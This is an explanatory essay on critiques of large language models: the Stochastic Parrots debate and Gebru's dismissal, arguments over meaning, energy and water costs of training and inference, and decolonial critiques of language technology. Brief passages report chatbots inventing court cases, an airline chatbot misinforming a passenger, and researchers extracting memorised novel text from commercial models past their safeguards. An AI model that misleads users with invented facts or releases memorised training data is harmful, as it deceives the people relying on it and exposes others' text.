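Google said that Gebru had resigned. Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, told staff that the paper had been submitted for internal review only a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google also objected to an email Gebru had sent colleagues criticising its diversity efforts. Her supporters answered that Google did not normally hold papers to this standard. Headlines collected on Bender's web page *Stochastic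 Parrots* reflect the disagreement, with *MIT Technology Review* referring to the paper that "forced Timnit Gebru out" and *VentureBeat* to an "exit".

Google and Gebru disagree about whether she was fired or resigned, but they agree that Google wanted the paper withdrawn, that Gebru offered to leave at a later date if Google would not meet her conditions, and that Google ended her employment at once.

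Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and about Gebru's treatment. The published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". The name is a pseudonym, according to the encyclopaedia article *Stochastic parrot*.

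A company's intervention over a particular critical paper is more direct evidence of company influence than counts of company authors in NLP papers, but one case cannot show how often companies intervene. The intervention also failed to keep the criticism quiet, and the dispute probably brought the paper many of its readers.

### Is size the problem?

Yoav Goldberg, an NLP researcher, published a reply, *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg, 2021), in January 2021, before the conference. He endorsed most of the paper's content but thought the question in its title was the wrong one. Small models can also learn from bad text, repeat stereotypes and be hard to interpret. They can even use more energy than large ones, and Switch-C, the largest model the paper lists, was more efficient than some of the smaller ones. Goldberg feared that journalists and regulators would conclude that small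 models were harmless.

That fear was reasonable, and most of the paper's concerns also apply to small models. But Goldberg goes too far in saying that none of them is about size. Documentation debt grows with the amount of text, because a team that can read ten thousand pages can't read a billion. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also reports that larger models leak more of their training data. A commenter on Goldberg's piece added that larger models are harder to study in practice because running them takes several expensive processors.

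Goldberg also called the paper politically one-sided. He read its section on harms as a demand that models describe the world as its authors think it should be, and argued that a language model might legitimately reflect how people write. A model trained on text without slurs couldn't recognise them, so it would be useless for detecting abuse. Historians studying old prejudices would want those prejudices in the model.

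Other commenters replied that the paper describes what could happen if people publish or rely on a model's output, not what every model must be like. Goldberg later added that anyone who read it that way could accept both positions. Bender and colleagues were already close to Goldberg on one practical point, since they had criticised Google's word list because deleting every page with a forbidden word removes legitimate speech. One commenter made a better objection to Goldberg by pointing out that web text isn't a neutral record of how people use language, and that a model may exaggerate its patterns.

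### Form and meaning

The claim that language models have no access to meaning came from the earlier paper by Bender and Koller. They define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the movements of a signer's hands. *Meaning* is a relation between form and what the speaker is trying to achieve, which lies outside language. They represent this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), in which the expression *e* can be used to convey the communicative intent *i*. Understanding *e* means recovering *i* from it. They argue that a system trained only on expressions has no way to learn which intents go with them.

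In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages by underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how one person will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place.

The octopus manages small talk, where a plausible reply is good enough. When the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't connect "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it sends back a compliment of a kind it has seen before. The islander may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with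 this!"

Some critics reject the definition of meaning. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that many words get their meaning from their relations to other concepts. "Justice" refers to no object, and people can reason about the king of San Francisco although there isn't one. Postage stamps could be made of glass or be larger than a house, so no list of objects fixes what a stamp is. Something is a stamp because someone pays for it to have a letter delivered. Text contains a great deal of information about such relations because the people who wrote it had the concepts.

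Piantadosi and Hill add that researchers must look inside a model to find out what it has learned, and can't determine this from its training data. Earlier research had found that a model trained only on text could recover important parts of how colours relate to one another, and that a few examples linking words to colours were enough to align the two. Piantadosi and Hill don't think this amounts to full human understanding. Their octopus has never seen a coconut and lacks part of the concept, much as someone who has never heard of H₂O lacks part of the concept of water.

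Other critics accept that words must refer to things but doubt that each speaker needs direct contact with those things. Most people who talk about the Andromeda galaxy, for example, have never observed it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a leading philosophical view, associated with Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, that speakers can refer to things through a chain of earlier usage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models trained on a community's writing may inherit reference in the same way. The same paper reports that about half of the NLP researchers who answered a 2022 questionnaire agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

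Bowman accepts the argument under some definitions of meaning but questions what follows from it. On Bender and Koller's definition, a translation program could learn a detailed model of the world from text alone, use it to interpret every sentence, and translate perfectly, yet still have no access to meaning. The argument therefore can't be used to predict how well a system will do on tasks that consist entirely of text, though many researchers who cited it wrote as if it could.

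Bowman thinks such underclaiming is dangerous even when it is meant to restrain companies. A company that uses a program every day knows whether it works, so if critics say the program understands nothing, the company may conclude that they are also wrong about the harm to other people. Bowman also points out that critics often cite failures of systems that newer ones have surpassed. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one test of common-sense reasoning, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%.

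### Proofs by parrots

Bowman's warning looks well judged in 2026. In September, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, found it in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof, which shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

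In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, Bender said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball. That can't be an adequate description of systems that find proofs of this kind, because drawing plausible sentences at random could not produce a long, correct proof of an open problem. Other predictions also failed. A commenter on the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls that Bender and Koller thought no pure language model could complete "three plus five equals".

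Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition can reasonably reply that formal mathematics may be the ideal subject for a system that handles form without meaning. A program that checks a formal proof uses only the proof's form. It tests whether each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, and it needs no information about what a fluid is. Bender and colleagues had said that language models succeed only at tasks that can be done by manipulating linguistic form, and on this reading that is still true.

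The problem with the reply is that it now rules out very little. In 2021, readers took the claim to mean that language models would soon reach a limit. If the tasks that need only form include original mathematics, we can no longer predict what a system will be unable to do from its lack of meaning.

The paper's argument concerns systems trained only to predict text, but developers now also train models on people's judgements of their answers and connect them to other software. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line and largely sympathetic reading, doubts that connecting a model to live information changes much, since a train timetable, for example, still reaches it as text. Salvaggio has the most trouble accepting the paper's claim that generated text has no basis in any model of the reader's mind, because a whole industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. In Cybernetic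 Forests' *On Flocks*, Salvaggio is less willing to apply the parrot label to systems made of several agents.

Mitchell and Bender, who co-wrote the paper, have since taken different positions too. In 2026 Mitchell published a post, "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot", which *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* discusses. The post distinguishes language models from the AI systems built around them and applies the phrase only to the models. Mitchell presents the phrase as a warning against assuming that a system that writes like a person must also think like one. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues instead that "AI" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist.

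*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrots". It regards some as refuted, such as the idea that models merely look up which words tend to follow which. Whether others are true depends on what one means by reasoning or goals. The claim that has held up best is that a language model can't take responsibility for what it writes. The essay correctly objects that this concerns the model's social position rather than its abilities, but responsibility was a large part of what worried Bender and colleagues.

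Most of the paper's arguments don't depend on its claim that language models don't understand language. The word list removed the same pages either way, and the concerns about value-lock, the limits of audits, documentation debt and leaked personal data are equally unaffected. Only the complaint about misdirected research depends heavily on that claim. If models do learn something about meaning from text, making them larger was a reasonable way to study language understanding. Results since 2021 strongly suggest that it was at least a productive way to build useful systems.

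The warning about fluent text is a mixed case. Bender and colleagues base it on the claim that the machine means nothing, but it needs only the weaker premise that readers assume somebody vouches for the words when nobody does. In a footnote, they suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Courts can hold the organisation accountable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

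### How the predictions turned out

**Bias.** Bender and colleagues expected models to reproduce both open abuse and subtler prejudice, and the subtler kind has proved much more persistent. In the dialect experiments described earlier, training with human feedback reduced open prejudice but not covert prejudice, and tests in 2026 still found the covert kind. These results confirm that bias persists, but not the paper's further prediction that models amplify it. Showing that would require comparing the models' output with the text they learned from.

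**Synthetic text in training data.** As Bender and colleagues expected, text written by models has entered the training data of later models. They were thinking of generated text collected from the web by accident, but developers now also produce it on purpose when human text runs short. In laboratory experiments in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the output of earlier ones and found that rare patterns in the original text disappeared first. That would be bad for groups whose writing was already scarce. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents the problem. Outsiders can't easily tell whether stereotypes accumulate in this process, because most leading developers don't publish their training data.

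The prediction about memorised data has held up well. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting long, nearly word-for-word passages of books from commercial chatbots, including most of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This shows that safeguards added after the paper had not stopped models from storing and releasing training text. The result doesn't measure the risk to privacy, because a famous novel appears on the web many times and is easier to memorise than one person's address.

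"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" predicted that people would mistakenly trust fluent text, and they have, sometimes when checking it was part of their job. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed hundreds of court cases involving material invented by AI. Better models complicate the prediction, because trusting a system that is usually right is often sensible. But the remaining errors become harder to notice because fewer readers look for them.

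**Concentration of resources.** The paper warned that the cost of large models would limit who could take part in research. NLP papers' dependence on company-made models, described earlier, is consistent with this warning. Models that anyone can download have reduced the effect by letting universities study systems they could never have trained, but companies still decide what to build. Gebru now treats this concern as central. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), an interview published in November, she criticises data centres for the environmental damage they do and says they aren't really necessary.

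"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was mostly wrong to expect that models would be retrained infrequently. The large companies have found the money to release new models several times a year, and chatbots can search the web for events that happened after their training. But newer text doesn't automatically bring newer attitudes. The dialect prejudices that Hofmann and colleagues found in language models resembled American attitudes of the 1930s, although the models had learned from text written mostly in the twenty-first century. Old values can evidently survive in a model without infrequent retraining, the cause that Bender and colleagues emphasised, and retraining more often will not remove those values if they are still in the new text.

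## How large is the environmental cost of language models?

Most of a language model's environmental impact comes from the electricity it uses. Power stations emit carbon dioxide when they generate that electricity, and many data centres evaporate water to cool their computers. Researchers report emissions in CO₂ equivalent (CO₂e), the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming as all the greenhouse gases emitted. The impacts of one experiment, one question to a chatbot and the whole industry differ so much in scale that a correct figure for one can badly mislead people about another.

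### The 284-tonne estimate

The best-known early figures come from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They trained several popular models for up to a day each on graphics processors (GPUs) and repeatedly measured the machines' power draw. They multiplied the average draw by the full training times reported in the original papers to estimate energy use, then converted that to carbon emissions. Training BERT emitted an estimated 0.65 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, roughly one passenger's share of a flight across the United States.

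Their largest estimate was for a *neural architecture search*, in which a program tries thousands of model designs to find a better one. Researchers at Google had used such a search to find the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the design behind most language models. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search emitted 284 tonnes, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel. The resulting model beat the best earlier English-to-German translation score by 0.1 points.

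The calculation behind all these figures is a multiplication:

emissions = number of chips × hours × power per chip × data-centre overhead × carbon intensity of the grid

The overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. An overhead of 1.58 means cooling and other equipment add 58% to the computers' electricity use. Carbon intensity is the CO₂e emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity.

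Strubell and colleagues had to reconstruct the search from Google's paper. They assumed that it would have needed 274,120 hours on a machine with eight GPUs drawing 1,515 watts. Multiplying by 1.58 for data-center overhead gives 656,347 kWh, and the average American grid emitted about 0.43 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, found this far too high. Most of them worked at Google, and they included the people who had run the search. To save time, the search had tested its candidate designs on a smaller model, with an eighth as much data in each training step. Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size training throughout. Correcting that alone cut the estimate to 15.2 tonnes. Google had also used its own, more efficient chips in a data centre with an overhead of only 1.10. The search ran on 200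 chips for 6.8 days (163.2 hours), and each chip, with its share of the supporting equipment, drew 208 watts on average:

- 200 × 163.2 hours × 208 watts = 6,789 kWh
- 6,789 kWh × 1.10 = 7,468 kWh
- 7,468 kWh × 0.431 kg per kWh = 3,219 kg, or 3.2 tonnes

The original estimate was 88 times higher. Journalists had also reported it as the emissions from training one model, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" described it in much the same way. But the estimate was for a search for a model design, and researchers can run a search once and reuse the design it finds. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a Google chatbot, saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times the search's emissions.

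The correction came from Google, whose emissions were in dispute, and outsiders couldn't check its power readings. They could check the main error, because Google's original paper described the smaller test model, but Patterson and colleagues admit that the necessary details were scattered through that paper. They thank Strubell for suggestions on their own paper and endorse the 2019 paper's call for researchers to report training time and hardware.

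The formula and the warning about growth were both sound. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly twice the mistaken figure for the architecture search.

### From one experiment to a frontier model

Strubell and colleagues also examined the logs of one of their own projects, which won a best-paper award at EMNLP in 2018 for a system that analyses the grammar and meaning of sentences. Their figures suggest that the final training run may reveal little about a project's environmental impact.

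| Work | Electricity | CO₂e |
|---|---|---|
| The award-winning system, one training run | 41 kWh | 18 kg |
| The same system, all development | 82,000 kWh | 36 tonnes |
| Evolved Transformer search | 7,500 kWh | 3.2 tonnes |
| GPT-3, final training run | 1,287,000 kWh | 552 tonnes |
| Mistral Large 2, to January 2025 | not published | 20,400 tonnes |

Over six months the team ran 4,789 training jobs, the equivalent of about 60 GPUs running day and night. Most of the energy went into trying out settings and designs. Repeating runs to check that a result is reliable uses still more, so good experimental practice can conflict with limiting energy use.

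Few academic projects emit anywhere near as much as training GPT-3 did. A return flight between San Francisco and New York emits about 1.2 tonnes per passenger, so a researcher who trains one small model and flies to a conference to present it probably emits far more by flying. That comparison does not hold for a team that runs thousands of jobs, and it does not account for emissions by the companies whose large models academics build on.

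The figure for Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, comes from Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). Mistral AI worked with a consultancy and France's environmental agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the results. The total includes hardware manufacturing, which the GPT-3 figure omits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Mistral AI calls the total the footprint of training but says it covers 18 months of use, so readers can't separate the footprint of training from that of use.

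Even this is more than most rivals disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic publish no emissions data, reduction targets or sustainability reports, according to ServerNews' *Конец ESG-эпохи?* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg article. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) forecast that total emissions from training would fall if the whole field adopted the most efficient models, chips and data centres. That forecast is hard to test because nobody outside the companies has the figures.

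### What one answer uses

Training happens once for each model, but a popular model then answers questions for months. Even before ChatGPT was released, Nvidia and Amazon estimated that using models, rather than training them, accounted for 80% to 90% of machine-learning computing. In the summer of 2025, three companies published figures for the environmental cost of a single answer.

| Company | Energy | CO₂e | Water | What it leaves out |
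|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.34 Wh | – | 0.3 mL | How it measured, and what it counted |
| Google | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 mL | Training, external networks, users' devices, water used by power stations |
| Mistral AI | – | 1.14 g | 45 mL | Energy use, users' devices |

OpenAI's numbers come from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Google gave much more detail in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which measured the power used by the machines that serve the Gemini chatbot. Of the 0.24 watt-hours, the specialised AI chips used 0.14, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, and idle backup machines and data-centre overhead 0.02 each. Many benchmarks count only the AI chips. Google says the total is less energy than a television uses in nine seconds.

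The 0.24 Wh figure is a careful measurement of a typical text prompt, but not of an average one. Google ranked its models by energy per prompt, found the model that handled the median prompt, and reported that model's average. Elsworth and colleagues chose a median because a few demanding prompts use a disproportionate share of the energy. For the same reason, multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would not give Gemini's total consumption.

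The carbon figure also depends on Google's choice to deduct the clean energy it buys under contract, which reduces its carbon intensity from 345 to 94 grams per kWh. Without the deduction, the electricity for a typical prompt would account for 0.083 grams instead of 0.023, and the total, including hardware, would be about three times as high. The deduction has some justification, because such contracts can finance new wind and solar farms, but the local grid may still be burning gas when the prompt arrives.

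Mistral AI doesn't make this deduction. It also counts more of the supply chain and assumes an answer of 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Its carbon figure is 38 times Google's, but because the methods differ, this doesn't mean its model emits 38 times as much carbon for the same work.

Independent researchers can measure models that anyone can download, and *From Prompts to Power* (2025) reports more than 32,500 measurements on 155 model designs. But Elsworth and colleagues point to two benchmarks that differed sixfold on the energy used by the same Llama model. Some laboratory tests also process one request at a time, whereas companies save energy by processing many together.

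Outsiders have to estimate how much energy closed models use. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group released CLEER, a method that measures open models under realistic conditions and matches each closed model to the open models that perform most like it. The estimated energy for the same task varied more than thirtyfold between models. A typical session with an agent used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model, and a heavy session used more than 100 times as much. CLEER can't serve as an independent check on Google, because its Gemini estimates start from Google's disclosure.

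The group found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. Google, by contrast, reports that a typical prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. Both could be right, because a company can reduce the energy a typical prompt uses by giving more of the work to a small model, even while its most capable models use as much energy as before.

### Water

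Google's figure of 0.26 mL of water is about five drops. Pengfei Li and colleagues had estimated 10 to 50 mL for a medium-length answer from GPT-3. They studied an older model and included the water that power stations evaporate to generate electricity, whereas Google counts only the water used for cooling at its data centres.

A global average of water use is a poor measure of local harm, because a litre matters more in a drought than in a wet region. Google says its new data centres in places with high water stress will normally use air cooling. This protects local water supplies but can increase electricity use, because evaporating water is an efficient way to cool. Mistral Large 2 had used 281,000 cubic metres of water by January 2025, roughly 110 Olympic swimming pools, but judging the damage would require knowing where that water came from.

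### Cheaper answers and rising demand

The figures for single answers give the industry's defenders a strong case. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. People who worry about the climate have little reason to feel guilty about asking a chatbot a question.

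Total demand has still risen. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity use grew 17% that year across all data centres and 50% in those focused on AI. The agency expects the total to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity that year. These totals include video streaming, company databases and much else besides language models.

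Total energy use can rise even as AI becomes more efficient, because people use it more and for heavier work. Suppose chats and agents both come to need a tenth of the energy they need today. A user who then replaces one chat with one typical agent session will still use 2.7 times as much energy as the chat uses today. Cheaper computing may encourage more and heavier use, though some of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

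The effect on the climate depends on where the electricity comes from. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, but developers are also planning gas plants beside data centres, mostly in the United States. The agency expects emissions from data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

The climate writer Ketan Joshi (2026) argues in *BRIEFING* that AI may already emit more over its whole life cycle than all international aviation. The agency's projection implies that generating electricity for all data centres now emits only about 175 million tonnes, well below aviation. Joshi's count is broader and describes what may be true, so the agency's figure is safer for electricity alone.

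AI might also reduce emissions elsewhere, for example by helping factories waste less energy. According to the agency, well-documented uses could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is nearly four times what it expects data centres to use in 2030. However, these savings depend on removing barriers to adoption, so they can't yet offset current emissions, and much of the technology isn't a language model. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* summarises the present position in its title. Carbone 4, the consultancy that worked with Mistral AI, says that some uses of AI cause high emissions and that companies should count those too.

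### Who bears the damage

Bender and colleagues treated the environmental impact of language models as a question of justice. They asked whether it was fair for people threatened by rising seas in the Maldives, or flood victims in Sudan, to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building similar models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

Part of this argument has weakened. Current models handle many languages, and Google Translate added Dhivehi in 2022. Patterson and colleagues had already answered the argument by citing a Google translation model that covered 100 languages. Training it emitted 4.3 tonnes, and it improved translation more for languages with little data, such as Yoruba, than for Spanish. They calculated that if two billion people used the model, each person's share of the training emissions would be less than the emissions from sending one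 text message. But the two billion were potential users, and languages with less data still tend to get worse tools.

The burden is still unequal, because poor countries exposed to floods and heat have contributed little to climate change, while the profits from AI go mostly to companies in rich ones. The same is true of flying and most other heavy energy use in rich countries. This inequality doesn't mean that any one experiment does noticeable harm, because 18 kg of CO₂e makes no detectable difference to a flood. The objection is stronger against an industry that plans to double its electricity use, and that industry has an obligation to show that the benefits reach the people who share the burden.

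Language models also have local effects, because a chatbot's users may live anywhere but its data centre draws on one region's water and power grid. The International Energy Agency finds that data centres can raise electricity prices where supply is tight, although good planning can prevent this. Seven in ten Americans oppose building data centres in their area, according to *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026). This opposition shows that many people doubt the benefits will reach them, though it doesn't prove harm.

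### Green AI, calculators and climate model cards

In "Green AI" (2020), Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed judging research by its efficiency as well as its accuracy. They contrasted this with "Red AI", which gets better scores by using more computing. In their analysis, the computing needed to produce a result is proportional to *E* × *D* × *H*, where *E* is the computing needed to process one example, *D* is the size of the training dataset and *H* is the number of experiments used to choose the settings. In a small sample of ACL papers, they found that about 90% aimed for better accuracy and about 10% for better efficiency.

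"Green AI" recommended that researchers report the number of arithmetic operations, because carbon emissions depend on where and when a program runs. Patterson and colleagues found that location alone could change emissions five- to tenfold, even within one company. Counting operations allows a fairer comparison of two algorithms, but it can't replace measuring energy use. In Patterson and colleagues' study, GPUs performed on average 3.5 times less computation per watt than specified.

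Researchers who can't measure their energy use can estimate it. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) offered an online calculator based on hardware, running time and location, and a later tool, CodeCarbon, tracks a program as it runs. When Patterson and colleagues compared two calculators with their own figures, the calculators' estimates ranged from about half to nearly two and a half times those figures. Such estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a small experiment from a large one, but not to rank two similar models.

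Daniel Hershcovich and colleagues proposed a *climate performance model card* in 2022. Researchers use it to report whether the model is public, how long the final training run took, how long all the experiments took, how much power the hardware drew and where it ran. A fuller version adds the energy mix, the emissions from training and from a single use, and any expected environmental benefit. Reporting the final run separately from all the experiments addresses the problem that Strubell and colleagues had found. A card for Strubell and colleagues' own system would have listed 120 hours for one model and 239,942 hours for the whole project.

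Two ACL conferences in 2021 created tracks for "Efficient and Green" research, and the Responsible NLP Checklist includes a question about authors' computing budgets. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, gives star ratings for energy efficiency. But voluntary reporting has spread slowly. Joel Castaño and colleagues found in 2023 that carbon emissions were reported for only 1,417 of the well over 100,000 models on Hugging Face, and that the share had stopped growing. Fowler and colleagues observe that evaluators test models extensively for accuracy, speed and cost, but not for sustainability. A bill introduced in the US Congress in March 2026 would require data centres to report their environmental effects.

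Reporting alone also doesn't help researchers who can't afford the computing. Strubell and colleagues therefore asked governments to fund shared academic computing centres. They calculated that the hardware for their own project would have cost $145,000, about half the price of renting it from a cloud company, and other projects could have used it afterwards.

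## What does a decolonial critique of language technology claim?

Decolonial critics of language technology argue that researchers repeat habits that began under colonial rule, often without noticing, and that the people whose languages are studied should take control of the research. The best-known version of this critique comes from Steven Bird, a computational linguist at Charles Darwin University in northern Australia. He focuses mainly on small, endangered languages and the researchers who hope to save them.

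### Coloniality

The central idea, *coloniality*, comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (Quijano, 2007) distinguishes it from colonialism, the formal rule of one society over another. Coloniality is a ranking of peoples and their knowledge that began under that rule and outlasted it. European conquerors divided the people they ruled into "races" and assigned work accordingly. Most colonies later became independent, but Quijano points out that the world's most exploited people still belong mainly to the groups the conquerors defined.

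Coloniality also affects knowledge. According to Quijano, colonisers suppressed local ways of producing and expressing knowledge, then taught some of their subjects European ones. European culture became attractive because it offered a share of power. Europeans also came to see themselves as the ones who study and everyone else as objects of study. Critics of NLP see the same relationship when a researcher treats speakers only as a source of recordings.

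Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, carried the idea into computing. Two of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI company. They describe three ways in which old patterns of power continue:

- *Algorithmic oppression* occurs when automated systems keep one group below another, as when police software learns from records of discriminatory policing.
- *Algorithmic exploitation* occurs when companies take unfair advantage of people with little protection. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data-protection law was weaker there than in Britain.
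- *Algorithmic dispossession* occurs when rules concentrate power or assets in a few hands. In 2019 India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign an international declaration on data flows that they thought ignored their concerns.

A sceptic could explain such cases without mentioning colonialism, because a company looking for cheap labour and weak laws will go to poor countries whatever their history. Mohamed and colleagues answer that colonial history helps explain why those countries are poor and weakly regulated, and they cite economic research linking the two. Both explanations can be true. Mohamed and colleagues propose fairly general remedies. They want researchers to question the assumptions behind technical choices as they make them, to learn from people outside the centres of power as well as teach them, and to build political ties with the people affected.

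### From recordings to a revived language

In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, Bird (2020) partly criticised his own career. He had spent years building software for collecting recordings, and in about 2015 he went to Arnhem Land, an Aboriginal region of northern Australia, hoping to collect them on a larger scale. He lived in a community there and took part in the work of a school, a ranger programme and an arts centre. He came to think that treating languages as data alienated their speakers and did nothing about the injustices that had endangered the languages. Australian governments had denigrated Aboriginal languages, and children had faced punishment for speaking them.

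Many researchers assume, often without saying so, that technology can save a language through a chain of steps. Speakers and linguists make recordings and transcribe some of them, and engineers use the transcripts to train software that helps linguists process more recordings. Teachers then turn the results into lessons, and people start speaking the language again. The organisers of a 2019 conference at UNESCO's headquarters went further and warned that languages without such technology would be "less and less used".

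Bird finds little support for this chain. He writes that after 25 years of documenting endangered languages, there is "scant evidence" that documentation has played a significant part in saving them. Technologists mostly build prototypes for the early steps and evaluate only those, for example by counting transcription errors. They don't check whether anyone speaks the language more as a result. The chain also leaves out the speakers' decisions, although a language survives largely because parents and grandparents use it with children.

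Scant evidence of a benefit doesn't show that there is none, especially when hardly anyone has measured it. Documentation may also be necessary but not sufficient. Where the last fluent speakers have died, their descendants need records to learn from, and Bird himself wants archives to make existing recordings easier to use. His criticism is strongest against the many papers whose introductions promise to help an endangered language survive, because building a more accurate speech recogniser for a language doesn't show that the work is helping it survive.

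### "Zero resource", "gold data" and "unwritten languages"

Bird also objects to three common labels because they make speakers and their knowledge easy to overlook.

In a "zero resource" experiment, a program must find the sounds or words of a language from recordings, with little or no help from experts. Bird describes a speech scientist who asked a linguist for recordings and translations but didn't want the linguist's transcriptions, dictionary or list of the language's sounds. According to Bird, outsiders have already identified and classified every language, and at least a word list always exists. A researcher who wanted to help speakers would use it. The restriction makes sense for studying how a system could learn from sound alone, as infants do, but it is much harder to defend as a way to help people who already have a dictionary. Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and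 other High-Resource Scenarios*, makes an exception for research on how children acquire language.

"Gold data" means examples that researchers treat as correct. For speech, they usually want clean recordings of one person talking, with a transcript of every word. But a transcriber has to decide what counts as a word and how to handle hesitations, so transcribing always involves interpretation. Speakers may also dislike having their slips preserved, and many would rather produce a polished version for others to learn from. In Arnhem Land, Bird found that people wrote down just enough to reconstruct a story later. He therefore proposes *sparse transcription*, in which speakers and learners pick out important words, discuss what they mean and gradually fill in more of the text.

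Calling a language "unwritten" defines it by something it lacks and implies that it should be written down. Bird thinks this treats the needs of major written languages as everyone's needs, and regards the assumption that a language needs writing as a colonial habit. Quijano, however, sees the loss of recorded forms of expression as part of the colonial injury. He says that conquest destroyed those of the great American civilisations and left the survivors "condemned to orality". The two views are compatible if the injury is that outsiders took the choice away, but then an appeal to coloniality can't settle whether a community today should develop a writing system.

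### What a dictionary app can do

To explain why the chain from recordings to revival usually fails, Bird uses a theory by the linguists Paul Lewis and Gary Simons. They list five conditions for keeping a language in use, known by their initials as the FAMED conditions. Suppose a team makes a dictionary app, with recorded pronunciations, for a language that mainly grandparents speak:

| Condition | What it requires | What the app might contribute |
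|---|---|---|
| Functions | People have uses for the language | A way to look up words, but few new occasions to talk |
| Acquisition | People can learn it well enough for those uses | Words and pronunciation, but little practice in conversation |
| Motivation | People see a benefit in learning it | Perhaps some prestige from seeing the language on a phone |
| Environment | Governments and other bodies support it | A grant, until the money runs out |
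| Differentiation | It has uses that the dominant language doesn't | Almost nothing, if everyone still sends messages in English |

The app alone is unlikely to get families speaking the language at home. It might do more if it were designed, for example, for children to visit places with their grandparents and record the stories that belong there. That would give the language a use that English doesn't already serve.

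Whether the app succeeds also depends on the goal. Lewis and Simons think a language can be stable at four levels: as a language of schooling and literature, as everyday speech among all generations, as a symbol of heritage that nobody speaks fluently, or as a well-kept archive. Bird cites an Australian survey in which most people cared less about proficiency than about identity, wellbeing and their connection with their language and culture. By that standard, an app that produced no fluent speakers could still be worth having, because some users might learn from it and others might value it as public recognition of the language. Bird takes the five conditions from Lewis and Simons without testing them, so they are more useful for spotting gaps in a plan than for predicting its results.

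### Community goals and contact languages

Bird wants researchers to build relationships before they propose any technology. In Aboriginal communities this often begins with "yarning", or sharing stories over tea about families, the place and the language. Researchers can then ask what people are already trying to do and whether software would help. When Bird asked two friends in Arnhem Land about their hopes for their language, they talked instead about passing on knowledge and teaching their children. He suggests that researchers support that work, for instance by helping learners make their own recordings or by returning archived ones to the community.

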